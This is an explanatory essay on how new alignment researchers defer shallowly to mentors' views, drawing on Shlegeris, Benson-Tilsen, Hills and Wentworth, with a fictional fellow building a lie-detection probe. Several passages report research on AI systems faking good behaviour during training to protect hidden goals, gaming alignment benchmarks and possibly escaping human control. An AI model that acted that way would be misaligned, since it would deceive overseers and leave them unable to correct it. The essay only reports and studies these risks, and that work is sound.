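# Shallow deference and imitative research among new alignment researchers

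## How people enter alignment research, and why they begin by trusting others

Alignment research is the attempt to make artificial intelligence act in line with human values and keep doing so as it becomes more capable. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the modern field grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. Most academics dismissed the field until quite recently, and AI companies and non-profits now do a growing share of the work.

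The field has several branches. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model. Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves. AI control researchers look for ways to limit the damage a model could do if it had the wrong aims. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot check unaided.

### From a first course to a first job

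Newcomers often start with a short course. One provider, BlueDot Impact, grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and had 400 participants in its first AI safety course a year later. It has now taught more than 10,000 people, some of them in AI governance or biosecurity, according to its *About us* page. Its *Technical AI Safety* course, for people with a technical background, is free and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. For each of six units, participants read and write for two or three hours, then join about eight others in a two-hour video discussion with a facilitator. The five hours spent on a unit are enough to learn what interpretability researchers are trying to do, but too few to find out whether they are right to try it.

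The usual next step is a fellowship, which is roughly 8 to 12 weeks of research under a mentor. MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London, planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest cohort yet. About 2,200 people applied, according to MATS's analysis of that summer's admissions, so roughly one applicant in eighteen received an offer. A language model screened and scored the applications. About 600 people in the track for experimental work then applied to particular mentors, who ranked the applicants they wanted. Applications have grown roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

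Each group of fellows at MATS works within a mentor's research agenda, which has its own questions, methods and assumptions about why the work would help make AI safe. MATS describes the agenda of Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, as identifying what the field still lacks and will need by the time artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) arrives, then picking the problems that researchers can study on today's models. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, offers fellows a more mathematical agenda that aims to explain systematically how neural networks produce their behaviour. Both groups look inside neural networks, but they expect different kinds of understanding to help.

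Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, usually write a research plan midway through, and present their results at a closing symposium. Their control over the project varies. In one large group, dozens of researchers pitch ideas, and the fellows get about a week to try some out before stating a preference. In a cybersecurity group, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow.

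Fellows then look for jobs, though some first do another 6 to 12 months of funded research. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In a 2025 survey that drew 123 responses, 32 alumni credited the fellowship with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, so the answers probably overstate the benefits. But they show that a mentor can also be a future referee, which can affect how freely a fellow questions the mentor's agenda.

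### Why everyone defers

To justify an interpretability project from the ground up, a fellow would need to know whether AI systems will soon be capable enough to be dangerous, and whether training could give them aims that their makers did not intend. She would also need to know whether a system could hide such aims from ordinary testing, whether examining its internal workings would reveal them, and whether a company would act on the discovery. Each question has its own literature, and some could occupy a career, so she could not settle them all during a twelve-week fellowship.

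A newcomer to alignment research begins by deferring, which means believing or doing something because of who holds or recommends it, without having judged the reasons herself. A patient defers in this way when she takes a vaccine on her doctor's advice without reading the trials. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that nobody can avoid deferring, because there are too many important questions for one person to consider thoroughly. He advises picking one every month or year, starting the long process of becoming an expert on it, and deferring on the rest for now. He has mentored many newcomers, and he recalls them going round workshops asking established experts what was important and what they should work on. This is only one mentor's recollection, but asking experts is a sensible thing to do in an unfamiliar field.

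Two terms distinguish what people have worked out from what they have taken on trust. An independent impression, which the community also calls an inside view, is what a person would believe from the arguments and evidence they have assessed, giving no weight to what others believe. An all-things-considered view is what the person believes after also giving weight to other people's opinions. For example, a student might read the arguments about a safety technique and estimate a 20% chance that it will still work on much more capable models. This is her independent impression. If she then learns that three experienced researchers put the chance at 60% and revises her estimate to 45%, that new estimate is her all-things-considered view.

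The second number may well be the better guide to action. But a listener who hears only "45%" cannot tell how much of it she worked out herself, and Benson-Tilsen asks people who adjust their estimates in this way to report both figures. He suggests something similar for opinions without numbers. People who think alignment is hard could say that the experts whose writing makes sense to them all call it hard, and that they have not tried the problem themselves.

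Someone who has studied a question closely may develop what the community calls a gears-level model, an account of how something works whose parts constrain each other, so that one surprise changes several predictions. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, gives one in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) for the danger that worries him most. He argues that companies will train AI systems on long projects, such as running a business, because systems that can carry them out are profitable. Gathering resources and influence helps a system succeed in such projects, so the training rewards it. He thinks enough of this training is likely to produce a system that consistently pursues its own goals over long periods. Most such systems would have a reason to behave well during training, because otherwise the training would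 change their goals. Once a system behaves well, training based only on results has nothing left to correct, whatever the system's real goals are.

The parts of this account depend on one another. If companies never trained systems on long projects, this particular reason to distrust good behaviour would disappear. The account also explains why the problem's absence when he wrote did not reassure Hubinger, since developers had done little training of the relevant kind. Someone who has learned only his conclusion, that future systems may fake good behaviour, can draw neither inference.

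### Why it is hard to know whom to trust

New chemists also defer to others, relying on textbooks that few of them will ever check. This seldom does much harm, because chemists largely agree on the basics and experiments tend to expose mistaken beliefs about reactions. New alignment researchers have much less of this protection.

Senior alignment researchers disagree about how hard the basic problem is, even when they work in the same building and look at much the same evidence. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, discusses automated audits in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In these audits, one AI system tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges what happened. Anthropic's models improved a great deal on this measure between May and November 2025, and fairly simple changes to training almost eliminated one serious kind of misbehaviour. Leike concludes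 that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He thinks it would be enough to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and that people can trust to do it, because people could still read and understand its work and nobody would have to align a vastly superhuman system directly.

Hubinger also likes the plan of handing research over to AI, but he doubts that it excuses people from working on the hardest parts themselves, partly because they might need to solve some of those parts first to make the automated researcher trustworthy. Both men say that today's models are the easy case, since people can still read and judge what the models produce. They disagree about how much evidence success on the easy case provides about the hard one.

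Other researchers are further apart, and the community often expresses their disagreement in terms of P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, though that is not quite the same event. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, while Yudkowsky still feared that there would be too little time to learn from mistakes.

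Researchers also differ over AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability. For example, "human-level AI within two years" is a short timeline. These estimates affect how people spend their time. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects a takeoff that soon might feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. The same belief could persuade a newcomer that there is no time to study the foundations.

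Disagreement among researchers matters more because results seldom show who is right. The central worry is about systems more capable than people, and Hubinger points out that overseers of such a system would have no ground truth, because its mistakes or deceptions could be too subtle for them to catch. Researchers have to use present models as substitutes for these systems, and they disagree about how good the substitutes are.

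Evidence about current models is also hard to interpret. By September 2026, after a wave of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Some researchers and industry leaders had come to think the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slower development. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes this change and calls the science of this risk nascent. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game the test. She also finds companies' safety claims too vague to confirm or refute cleanly. Anyone who had adopted others' optimism in January would have had to decide after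 the summer whether it was still justified, without an agreed test.

Professional evaluators also have to trust others to some extent. METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk that its models might act against human interests in high-stakes settings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. A newcomer who trusts such a review is also indirectly trusting the company's description of its own models.

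A newcomer also can't rely much on journals to sort strong work from weak. Alignment researchers often publish on preprint servers or on LessWrong, an online forum, because peer review is too slow for them. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Publishing quickly has real value. But the field also has a small network of people who often train, fund, employ and befriend one another, so five researchers who agree may not have reached their view independently.

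### Ines

Ines is a fictional researcher who took an ordinary route into the field. She wrote payment software for four years, took a six-week course in the evenings, and won a place on a twelve-week fellowship on her second attempt. Her mentor, who works on interpretability, offered three projects, and she chose the one on detecting lies.

She asks a language model a few thousand questions and instructs it to answer some truthfully and others falsely. She records the numbers in its internal layers as it answers, then uses them to train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the truthful answers from the false ones. By the sixth week the probe picks out the false answers nine times in ten. Her mentor hopes people will one day use such probes to detect when a far more capable model is deceiving them.

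Experts also disagree about this kind of work. Hubinger favours interpretability because a more capable model may be better at faking good behaviour in tests without being better at keeping the pretence out of its internal processing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out a model's internal mechanisms, "misguided". Transformer reports that he blames the surge on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Ines's mentor finds Hubinger's argument convincing, but nobody has yet asked Ines what she thinks of either view.

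At dinner with the other fellows, she says that her P(doom) is 30%. When a former colleague asks why she gave up a good job, she tells him that alignment is hard.

Shallow deference is the failure in which a new researcher adopts an agenda's vocabulary, probability estimates and way of posing the problem without knowing what supports them or what would overturn them. Her research can then look competent, but she has no way to adapt it when one of its assumptions fails.

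## Trusting an expert with and without understanding

When Ines tells her former colleague that alignment is hard, she is repeating something her mentor also believes, but her mentor can use the belief in ways Ines can't. It helps the mentor choose between two experiments, because each addresses a different part of the difficulty. The mentor could also describe results that would make alignment look easier, and name the part of the argument most likely to be wrong.

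Shallow deference means adopting an expert's view without being able to use it to decide what to do in situations the expert has not discussed, recognise evidence that should change it, or say where it might be mistaken. Often the person does not realise that she is deferring. A view held this way can still be true, and Ines may well be right that alignment is hard.

Informed deference means knowing whom one trusts, on which steps, why, and what would end that trust. A patient who takes a vaccine without reading the trials still knows that she is relying on her doctor, and she would ask someone else if she learned that the manufacturer was paying him.

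### Marking the steps taken on faith

Buck Shlegeris (2020), an AI safety researcher, explains the difference with a comparison from mathematics in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*. He recalls the argument that first persuaded him to take AI safety seriously: superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would matter enormously, and it was unclear how to choose a good goal for it, so it might be worth trying to find out.

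In hindsight, Shlegeris saw how much this left out. If AI gains power gradually, systems as capable as a few dozen people will exist before any system as capable as all of humanity, which makes it less clear how extinction would happen. Some other upheaval, such as a totalitarian government armed with new technology, might come first. And technical safety work might be of little use until researchers know what kind of technology they are trying to make safe. Shlegeris thinks there are good answers to all three objections, and ten years later he still accepted the conclusion. He does not regret believing it so quickly. He thinks his mistake was failing to notice that he had only a proof sketch, which suggests why something might be true without working through every detail as a full proof must.

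He then turns to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove C. She plans to prove A, then that A implies B, then that B implies C. Before proving these parts, she wants to check that together they would prove C. So she writes "sorry" in place of each proof, and Lean treats that part as proved and checks the rest. She then replaces each "sorry" with a real proof, often by breaking the part into smaller steps with their own placeholders. She is finished when no placeholders remain.

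Shlegeris suggests doing something similar with beliefs. A newcomer would write out the argument for her work and mark every step she has not checked. One note might read "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so", referring to the philosopher known for his writing on superintelligence. Her beliefs need not change, but she now knows more precisely what outside information could change her mind.

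He lists four things that go wrong when people forget which steps they took on faith:

- They reason badly with the argument and about it, like a student who has only the illusion of understanding an economics textbook and cannot apply what she read.
- They repeat the argument in conversation without knowing whether it is relevant.
- They hear a counterargument that ought to change their minds, and do not notice that it should.
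- They look arrogant and careless when it turns out that they do not understand what they have been saying, which reflects badly on their whole community. Shlegeris writes that this happens often, and that he has been particularly guilty of it.

Missing a good counterargument probably does the most damage to research, because the person keeps working and nothing seems wrong. Shlegeris bases this on his own experience and conversations with dozens of people. He is fairly confident that the habit is good for him, and less confident that it would help everyone.

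### What a copied number leaves out

The same problem arises with probabilities. Suppose Ines's mentor thinks there is a 24% chance of one particular kind of catastrophe, in which an AI system behaves well during training to protect goals of its own. The mentor's estimate (the numbers are invented) has three steps:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Companies train AI systems heavily on long projects | 0.8 |
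| If they do, the training produces a system that hides goals of its own | 0.6 |
| If it does, nobody finds out before the system causes a catastrophe | 0.5 |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the mentor can multiply them: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24.

Then convincing experiments show that this kind of training produces hidden goals only half as often as the mentor expected. The second probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so the estimate falls to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12.

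Ines, who copied only "24%", cannot make this change because she does not know that her number includes a step about hidden goals. If she halved it after reading "half as often" in a headline, she would be right only by luck. If her mentor had read the experiments before giving her the number, halving it would count the same evidence twice.

Another expert might also say 24%, but calculate it as 0.8 × 0.3 × 1. This expert doubted that the training would produce hidden goals, but was certain that nobody would catch them in time if it did. The new experiments confirm what this expert had assumed, so the estimate stays at 24%. The two experts had seemed to agree, but now one thinks the catastrophe is twice as likely as the other does. A newcomer who had picked up "24%" as the view of sensible people in the field would not know which one to follow.

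Real estimates are seldom this neat. A catastrophe could happen in other ways, and Shlegeris warns that outside mathematics it is often better to weigh many arguments than to rely on one complete calculation. But someone who weighs many arguments still has to know which of them a new result affects.

### Deferring by degrees, and deferring in action

A person can also move towards an expert's probability without adopting it. The student in the earlier example, who went from 20% to 45% because three researchers had said 60%, in effect took a weighted average:

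new estimate = (1 − *w*) × her own estimate + *w* × the experts' estimate

*w* is the weight she gives the experts, from 0 (ignore them) to 1 (adopt their number). Hers was 0.625, since 0.375 × 20 + 0.625 × 60 = 45. If she later discovers that all three researchers relied on the same doubtful experiment, she can cut the weight to 0.25, which lowers her estimate to 30%. If instead her own reading raises her independent impression to 40%, the original weight gives an estimate of 52.5%. She could not make either adjustment if she had replaced 20% with 60% and forgotten her original number.

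In a short note called *Epistemic deference*, Issa Rice distinguishes this kind of averaging from picking one person to believe. Averaging other people's views is modest, but deferring to a single authority can be immodest, because it may mean disagreeing with nearly everyone else. For example, a newcomer is both deferential and immodest if she adopts her mentor's unusually high P(doom) and dismisses all the researchers who think it too high.

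Rice also suggests ways for a newcomer to choose whom to trust. The newcomer can check a random part of an expert's argument much more thoroughly than the rest, look at the expert's record of predictions, or see how the expert does on a subject the newcomer already knows well. Another way is to see whom other clever people defer to, though this is risky in a small field where they may all be deferring to each other. Spot checks and tests on familiar subjects are probably the most useful to a new alignment researcher, because predictions about very capable AI will take years to come true or fail.

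People defer in what they do as well as in what they believe. A fellow may run the experiment her mentor has chosen, although she would have chosen another, because a team gets little done if everyone follows a different plan. Large projects depend on this kind of deference, and it need not affect what she believes. It becomes a problem when she confuses acting on an assumption with having a reason to believe it. If her team assumes, for planning purposes, that probes like Ines's will work on more capable models, then after two months she may find herself telling visitors that they will, although nobody ever gave her a reason to think so.

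### What deference does to a person and to a group

Benson-Tilsen, who argues that nobody can avoid deferring, also listed the drawbacks of deferring in *Dangers of deference* (2022), including several for the person who defers. Her opinion lacks the details that led the expert to it, so it cannot guide her well or change correctly when new evidence arrives. Acting on it is discouraging, because she cannot fully see why the action is good. She also has less reason to learn if she is going to accept the expert's conclusion whatever she finds, and Benson-Tilsen thinks people sense this and stop looking.

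Less obviously, she may also take on beliefs the expert never held. Experts do not state most of what they think, so followers infer it from what the experts do. Suppose Ines's mentor runs every experiment on a small model because the group can't afford a larger one. Ines sees a respected researcher study small models year after year and concludes that they are enough to learn how deception works in large ones. That would explain her mentor's behaviour, but her mentor has never believed it.

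In a comment below the essay, Benson-Tilsen explains why such guesses tend to be cruder than the expert's real views. An expert's actions reflect one carefully worked-out belief mixed with many habits and rough intuitions, so someone who infers the belief from those actions gets a rougher version of it. When she later runs into a contradiction, she may avoid rethinking the belief because that would seem to go against the expert.

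Public relations can also mislead a new researcher. An expert may act in public as if she held a belief she doesn't hold, perhaps to reassure an audience, and her followers may be the people who take the performance most seriously. They may also copy it, keeping up the appearance of a belief for no purpose. Benson-Tilsen therefore advises people to keep track of whether they are believing what someone told them, believing what they inferred from that person's actions, or adopting a pose. He also wants them to give substantial weight in their decisions to what they can see for themselves.

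Deference also has disadvantages for the group. If many members repeat opinions they took from each other, the group counts the same evidence several times, which can produce an information cascade. Its members also make the same mistakes and leave worthwhile directions unexplored. If they hand out money based on second-hand opinions, they become more vulnerable to hype, fraud and people who want power. These problems get worse when people choose an authority by how many others already defer to that person.

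Shlegeris had written that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, generally have better opinions the longer they have been in it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this fails on any question the whole movement gets wrong. On such a question, long-standing members would have worse opinions than newcomers, and nobody inside would notice. A trainee who defers only to alignment researchers takes the same risk, and could reduce it by also asking informed outsiders.

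*Dangers of deference* lists ways that deference could do harm, but gives no cases or figures to show how often each happens. One commenter thought it one-sided. He preferred the term "delegating" beliefs, because it suggests actively choosing whom to trust and about what. He argued that delegating saves a great deal of effort and probably makes people more accurate, provided they choose mainstream thinkers over contrarians. This is good advice about vaccines, but it helps less in alignment, where there may be no mainstream view to adopt.

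### Whether an expert can pass on understanding

If Ines doesn't know the reasons behind a belief, the obvious remedy is for her mentor to explain them. Philosophers generally agree that testimony, their term for learning something by being told it, can pass on knowledge. For example, a stranger who asks where the station is and gets a correct answer now knows where it is. But philosophers disagree about whether testimony can pass on understanding in the same way, and so about how much the mentor's explanation can achieve.

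Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, argues that a speaker usually can't give a listener understanding just by telling her something. Hills's subject is morality, but her account of understanding is useful elsewhere. She thinks that understanding why *p* is true, where *q* is the reason, requires several abilities. A person must be able to follow someone else's explanation, explain it in her own words, work out *p* from *q*, and give *q* as the explanation when given *p*. She must also be able to do the last two for a similar but not identical pair, *p′* and *q′*.

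Suppose Ines's mentor warns her that her probe may fail on a model that lies for its own purposes (*p*). She built the probe using a model that gave false answers because she told it to, so the probe may only detect that a model is following such an instruction (*q*). Ines writes this down. The next day another fellow shows her his probe for detecting flattery, built by instructing a model to flatter people. If Ines understood her mentor, she will see that his probe may have the same weakness. She may miss this if she only knows what her mentor said.

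Hills thinks people acquire such abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim, so telling someone the answer usually isn't enough. In a later paper, *Moral testimony* (2019), she distinguishes two methods of teaching. Transmission is ordinary learning from testimony and gives the student second-hand knowledge, while propagation gives first-hand knowledge.

Kenneth Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, replies that philosophers reach this conclusion because they think about difficult subjects. Almost anyone told to move the paddle to hit the square can understand how to play the early video game Pong, with no more work than it takes to understand the sentence. How easy something is to understand also depends on the listener. A boxer who has spent years fighting right-handers may be told that beating a left-hander is just the same, except that she has to counter the left. She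 now understands how to do it, because she can fit this into what she already grasps. A beginner told the same thing could still have a lot of work to do. Boyd concludes that an expert can sometimes give understanding directly to another expert, but may only be able to lay the groundwork for a novice.

Stephen Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, agrees that whether testimony can transmit understanding depends on how well prepared the listener is. He compares handing someone a corkscrew with handing over its parts. The more the other person has to assemble, the less it seems that you gave them a corkscrew. Philosophers who think testimony cannot transmit understanding believe that the listener always has to assemble it, whereas knowledge arrives whole. Grimm answers that even plain knowledge needs some assembly. If a linguist tells you that phonemes can take variant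 allophones, you will learn nothing unless you know what the words mean. Similarly, a newcomer who repeats a technical term from alignment without knowing what it refers to may have acquired no knowledge.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as testimony. Allan Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, points out that explaining something usually involves more than stating that it is so, because people also use comparisons, ask questions and argue back. He also thinks the abilities Hills describes are results of understanding, not parts of it, so people may be able to pass on understanding even though they cannot pass on those abilities.

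The dispute is still open. Paulina Sliwa argues that people understand why something is so when they know enough about why it is so, which would make understanding as teachable as knowledge. She also objects, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, that Hills's account cannot explain why first-hand experience matters to moral understanding. Michele Palmira replies to Sliwa in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

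If Hills is right, a trainee will not usually understand an argument just because her mentor has explained it clearly. She has to try it on new cases, which is why some mentors set exercises. If Boyd is right, timing matters more, because a remark that gives an experienced colleague new understanding may give a first-month fellow only something to repeat. She should learn the background and then ask again. Both views suggest that a newcomer who has only heard alignment's main arguments probably does not understand them yet, because they are difficult and she has little to connect them to.

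Neither view requires her to distrust her mentor in the meantime. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a post on a philosophy blog, accepts that testimony gives people knowledge at best, but denies that ignoring a reliable source would help them understand more. Hills also accepts that trusting a reliable person can be a first step. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at noticing it. Jones thinks he should have taken the word of the women who pointed it out. A newcomer whose judgement is still poor is in a similar position.

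### Hard cases

Among people near the edge of the definition, someone who defers openly is the easiest to classify. She says she thinks advanced AI is dangerous mainly because three researchers whose work she respects think so, that she has not checked their claims about training, and that she would reconsider if they began to disagree. She may not be able to interpret a new experiment on training, but she can still respond to evidence about the people she trusts. This informed deference is good enough for most questions, but less satisfactory for the main assumption of her own project. A commenter on *Dangers of deference* argues that people who want to make new discoveries should be especially wary of deferring on the topics they plan to specialise in.

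Someone who has memorised an argument is harder to judge, because she seems to know what supports her view. She can recite the mentor's three steps and even their probabilities. But suppose someone asks how the estimate would change if companies trained AI systems mostly on short tasks. If she can't see that the first probability should fall, her deference is still shallow, and she can do little more with what she copied than Ines could, even though she copied more.

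Someone else may have worked out her own model and got it wrong. She isn't deferring, but on Hills's account she doesn't understand either, because a person can understand why something is so only if it is so. Her model can still be useful. Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, thought that burning objects gave off a substance called phlogiston. Their theory and the modern one both predict that a flame in a closed container will go out. In the comments on his essay, Benson-Tilsen suggests that the theories' predictions diverged only when people worked out more of their implications, and that one theory had to become more and more complicated to avoid contradicting itself. A researcher who reasons from her own mistaken model can discover her error in this way, though for a while she may be further from the truth than a colleague who just believed the right person.

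The hardest case is someone who understands the technical reasons but accepts them only because of who gave them. Ines's mentor tells her that a model has to keep track of the truth to lie consistently, so a probe should be able to find a record of the truth inside it. Ines can explain this to others and apply it to new examples, but she has never looked at the evidence that models keep such a record.

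According to Hazlett, when a researcher depends on her mentor in this way, her acceptance of the explanation depends on how credible she thinks her mentor is. She can fairly refer anyone who asks for the underlying evidence to her mentor, and she can fairly blame her mentor if the explanation turns out to be wrong. Hazlett thinks the researcher can still have real understanding. She understands how the claims connect but defers on whether the first one is true. Her deference on that claim is informed if she knows this, but shallow if she thinks she has judged the whole argument because she can follow it. The technical detail makes shallow deference harder for anyone to notice, including her.

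Researchers can also work without a full account of why their research would help. Shlegeris once asked an AI safety researcher how a project would help align powerful AI if it went as well as possible, and the researcher had not really thought about it. Shlegeris believes this makes research less useful, but some of his readers disagreed. Jeff Kaufman replied that many academics, especially mathematicians, make progress by playing with ideas they do not yet understand. Max Daniel gave the example of squaring the circle, an ancient problem about what one can draw with a ruler and compass. Mathematicians settled it some 2,000 years later with modern number theory, which they might never have developed if everyone working on the problem had needed to say in advance how their work would solve it. Shlegeris answered that researchers need not convince anyone else, but they should have reasons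 that convince themselves.

Daniel then compared two people working on transparency, the study of how to make an AI model's workings visible. One can explain her choice only by saying that she saw the word on a list of relevant research directions. The other can think of many situations in which understanding transparency would help, so she has deliberately put off looking for a complete argument. She also shows that she knows the main arguments about AI risk. Daniel was pessimistic about the first person's work but thought the second might well have a good career. Only the first is deferring shallowly, though their papers might look much the same for a year or two.

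## Research as role-play

In Max Daniel's comparison, one researcher chose transparency because she saw the word on a list. The alignment community calls this LARPing, after live-action role-playing, a hobby in which people dress up and act as characters. Someone who LARPs as a researcher acts like an expert without having an expert's mental models.

John Wentworth (2023), an alignment researcher, applied the term to whole professions in *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP*. He argues that most people in most fields are playing a part, including many who do well, and that people who feel like impostors are usually right. He says he sometimes finds this model useful, but that it is probably not correct in every case.

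### Bengio and the median practitioner

Wentworth starts with Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for research on deep learning. Bengio doesn't know in advance what his experiments will show, but he has some idea of which questions matter and what stands in the way of answering them. Wentworth sees this in a paper Bengio co-wrote on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. During training, the signal used to adjust such a network travels back through every step and is multiplied at each one. If it is multiplied by 1.1 each time, it becomes nearly 14,000 times larger after a hundred steps. If it is multiplied by 0.9, it shrinks to about 1/38,000 of its original size. Either can ruin the training. Bengio and his co-authors built their network around operations that leave the size of a signal unchanged. Wentworth thinks people trying designs at random would be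 unlikely to find this idea, but that it comes naturally to someone already asking why the signal grows or shrinks so much.

Someone with this kind of knowledge can also judge other people's proposals. She can say that one addresses the wrong question, and that another would be valuable but would have to overcome a known obstacle.

Wentworth thinks the median person in machine learning can't do this. They have installed some software libraries, loaded a trained model, perhaps trained it a little further, and otherwise fiddled with a black box. They may know a rule of thumb such as "make it bigger", but they can't explain why things sometimes work and sometimes fail, so most projects with the same budget look about equally promising to them.

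Wentworth's argument doesn't depend on Bengio's models being right, and they may not be. He imagines two people walking around a dark room and bumping into things. The first remembers each spot where she hit something, but keeps hitting the same wall in new places. The second feels the surface, concludes that there is a wall, and avoids its whole length. She may be mistaken about where it runs, but she learns something from each bump about places she has not yet been.

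### Two accounts of a failed training run

In a comment under the essay, Wentworth compared two explanations of why training a neural network goes badly. Researchers train networks by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly measures the network's error, works out which small change to the network's internal numbers would reduce the error fastest, and makes that change. This is like walking downhill in fog, where position represents the network's internal numbers and height represents its error.

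One explanation is that training gets stuck in a local minimum, a point where the loss is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest possible. The other is that local minima are rare in networks with so many parameters, but long, narrow valleys with steep sides are common, and training moves slowly along the bottom of them.

A valley with only two settings, *x* and *y*, shows how the crawling happens. Suppose that

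error = ½*x*² + 50*y*²

The ground curves 100 times more sharply in the *y* direction than in the *x* direction, so the valley's condition number is 100. With a step size of 0.019, each step of gradient descent multiplies *x* by 0.981 and *y* by −0.9, so *y* jumps from one side of the valley to the other while *x* barely moves. After 20 steps from *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, *y* has shrunk to 0.12, but *x* is still at 0.68. Bigger steps help only up to a step size of 0.02, because above that the jumps in *y* grow.

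A researcher who suspects a valley can estimate the condition number, which is feasible even for a large network. She can also look for the back-and-forth pattern in the training steps, or switch to a training method designed for valleys. If she is right, all these tests should agree. If the condition number turns out to be low, or is unrelated to how well training goes, she also has to rethink other beliefs about what happens inside the network.

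A researcher who suspects a local minimum can do little except restart training from a different point and see whether the result improves. If it doesn't, she has learned almost nothing about the network. Wentworth does not say that either explanation is true, and he allows that the local minimum could be part of a richer model, but only the explanation about valleys is much of a gears-level model.

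Ines runs into a similar problem in her seventh week. Her probe does much worse on a new set of questions, so she tries more data, then a different layer, then a different classifier. All three are reasonable, but she has no guess about what is wrong that would favor one over the others.

### Impostors and estate agents

People with impostor syndrome feel that they are frauds and that their colleagues will find them out. Friends often reassure them that nobody knows what they are doing, which Wentworth thinks people say because it is comforting. Nobody has a perfect model of their field, but some people have far better models than others, and he thinks most self-described impostors have correctly noticed that they lack a good one. They may be no worse than their colleagues, because he thinks the typical colleague lacks one too.

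One commenter replied that impostor feelings come from comparison. He had never been bothered by not knowing something until he met people who knew a lot about it. If this is common, a fellow among experienced researchers may feel like a fraud even though she understands her project well, and someone with no model may feel confident among people who know even less. Wentworth gives no data linking the feeling to what people know, so Ines can't conclude much from whether she feels it.

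People without models can still succeed. Wentworth's grandfather sold houses for most of his life and did reasonably well. When business was slow in his later years, Wentworth asked him why clients chose him over other estate agents. His grandfather had never thought about it, but then realised that he had met many of them through town events and local politics, from which he had largely withdrawn. He had stumbled on a method and could tell from his sales that it worked, but he didn't know what it was, so he couldn't see why it had stopped working.

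According to Wentworth, how much such people contribute to a field depends on three conditions:

- how hard it is to build a first general model of what is going on
- how many easy discoveries are left
- how well people can tell whether something they tried has worked

A crowd of people trying things at random can produce most of a field's progress when models are scarce but easy discoveries are plentiful and feedback is good. This is much less likely if either the easy discoveries or the feedback is missing.

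Some alignment problems provide much better feedback than others. Someone trying to make a chatbot refuse more harmful requests can count the refusals the same afternoon, but there is no comparable measure of whether a system more capable than people would deceive its overseers. If Wentworth is right, researchers who are only playing the part can still help improve the chatbot, but they will seldom make progress on the question of deception and may not realize when they are making none.

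One commenter thought alignment's history favoured unprincipled methods. In his view, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, had achieved more than years of research into the mathematics of agency. Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, replied that most of the safety researchers he knew had actual models of why this technique would eventually stop working. The two were arguing about different parts of the field, and researchers get feedback on their work in only one of them.

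Wentworth thinks the worst thing about impostor syndrome is having to pretend. People earn degrees without learning the relevant models, which their employers then expect them to have. Pretending usually works because only people who have the models can see through it, and there are often few of them. But someone who is pretending can't easily say that she is still learning, or set aside time to learn. Ines has announced over dinner that her P(doom) is 30%, so it would now be awkward for her to ask the same people how anyone arrives at such a number. Wentworth advises people who feel like impostors to treat learning as their main job and, when an experiment fails mysteriously, to keep investigating until they know exactly what went wrong.

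### What the claim about the median rests on

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, asked which observations had led Wentworth to his view of the median practitioner. Wentworth answered that it was "mostly a gestalt sense from years of interacting with people in the space". His view drew partly on papers, blog posts and course syllabuses, including one syllabus that seemed to walk students through building and training standard networks. He had also talked to people working on machine-learning projects, some of them during the MATS fellowship. He had read CVs too, and inferred from them that people with little linear algebra probably couldn't use many of the models he had in mind.

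This is decent evidence that such practitioners exist and that Wentworth has met plenty of them, but poor evidence about the median practitioner. He did not sample the field, he judged people's understanding himself, and he offered no measurement that others could repeat. A syllabus or a CV records what people once studied, but they may have worked out a good deal since. Another commenter pointed out that people sometimes have experience and rules of thumb they can't put into words, and Wentworth could easily have mistaken them for people with no model.

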